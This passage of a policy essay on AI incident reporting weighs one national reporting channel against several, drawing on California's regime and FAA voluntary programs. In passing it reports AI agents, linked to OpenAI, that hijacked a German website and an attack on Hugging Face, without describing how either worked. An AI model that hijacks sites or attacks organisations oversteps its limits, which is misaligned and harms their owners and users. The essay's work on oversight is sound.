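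Parts of the proposed mix now exist. California takes reports from both developers and the public, and independent databases still collect public accounts, though Wei and Heim find that they often lack the details needed to draw safety lessons. No federal authority has yet set common legal requirements, and no independent board has the power to investigate. METR and Redwood Research did some investigation after the Hugging Face attack, but only because OpenAI allowed it.

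CSET also thought the country had a chance to build a system while the stakes were relatively low, but warned that time was running out. Much of that chance had gone by the time California's governor proposed emergency shutdown powers. Officials now have to define an incident while lawsuits over real incidents are already under way.

### One place for reports or several

An understaffed office could neglect a single AI channel, and any mistake in the channel's definition of an incident would apply to the whole country. If all developers reported only under a definition as narrow as California's, no government office could be sure of hearing about an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

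Scattered reports create the opposite danger, that officials will miss connections between incidents. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach became public. An office that knew about the website and about OpenAI's irregular activity that month could at least have asked whether they were connected. But no AI law clearly required a report of either event, so combining the state channels would not have helped. Officials need a wider definition of a reportable incident before they can see such patterns through a single channel.

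With a better definition, the case for collecting developers' mandatory reports in one place is stronger for AI than for cyberattacks. CISA may be able to recognize a criminal campaign from a sample of thousands of reports. An AI office might receive three useful reports about the same failure in a year, and if each went to a different state, each state could mistake the failure for an isolated accident. The same failure may also occur in more than one country. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Office could share relevant reports with American officials if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

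The main value of voluntary reports, by contrast, is that they come from people who see different things. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programs for groups such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. One study estimated that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports in the database and added details to another 7 percent.

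Developers could therefore have one mandatory channel, while employees, outside testers and victims used separate ones. All the reports could go into the same database, with names removed where necessary. A company like Hugging Face could then report an attack even if it didn't know that another company's AI had caused it, and officials could compare its account with the developer's.
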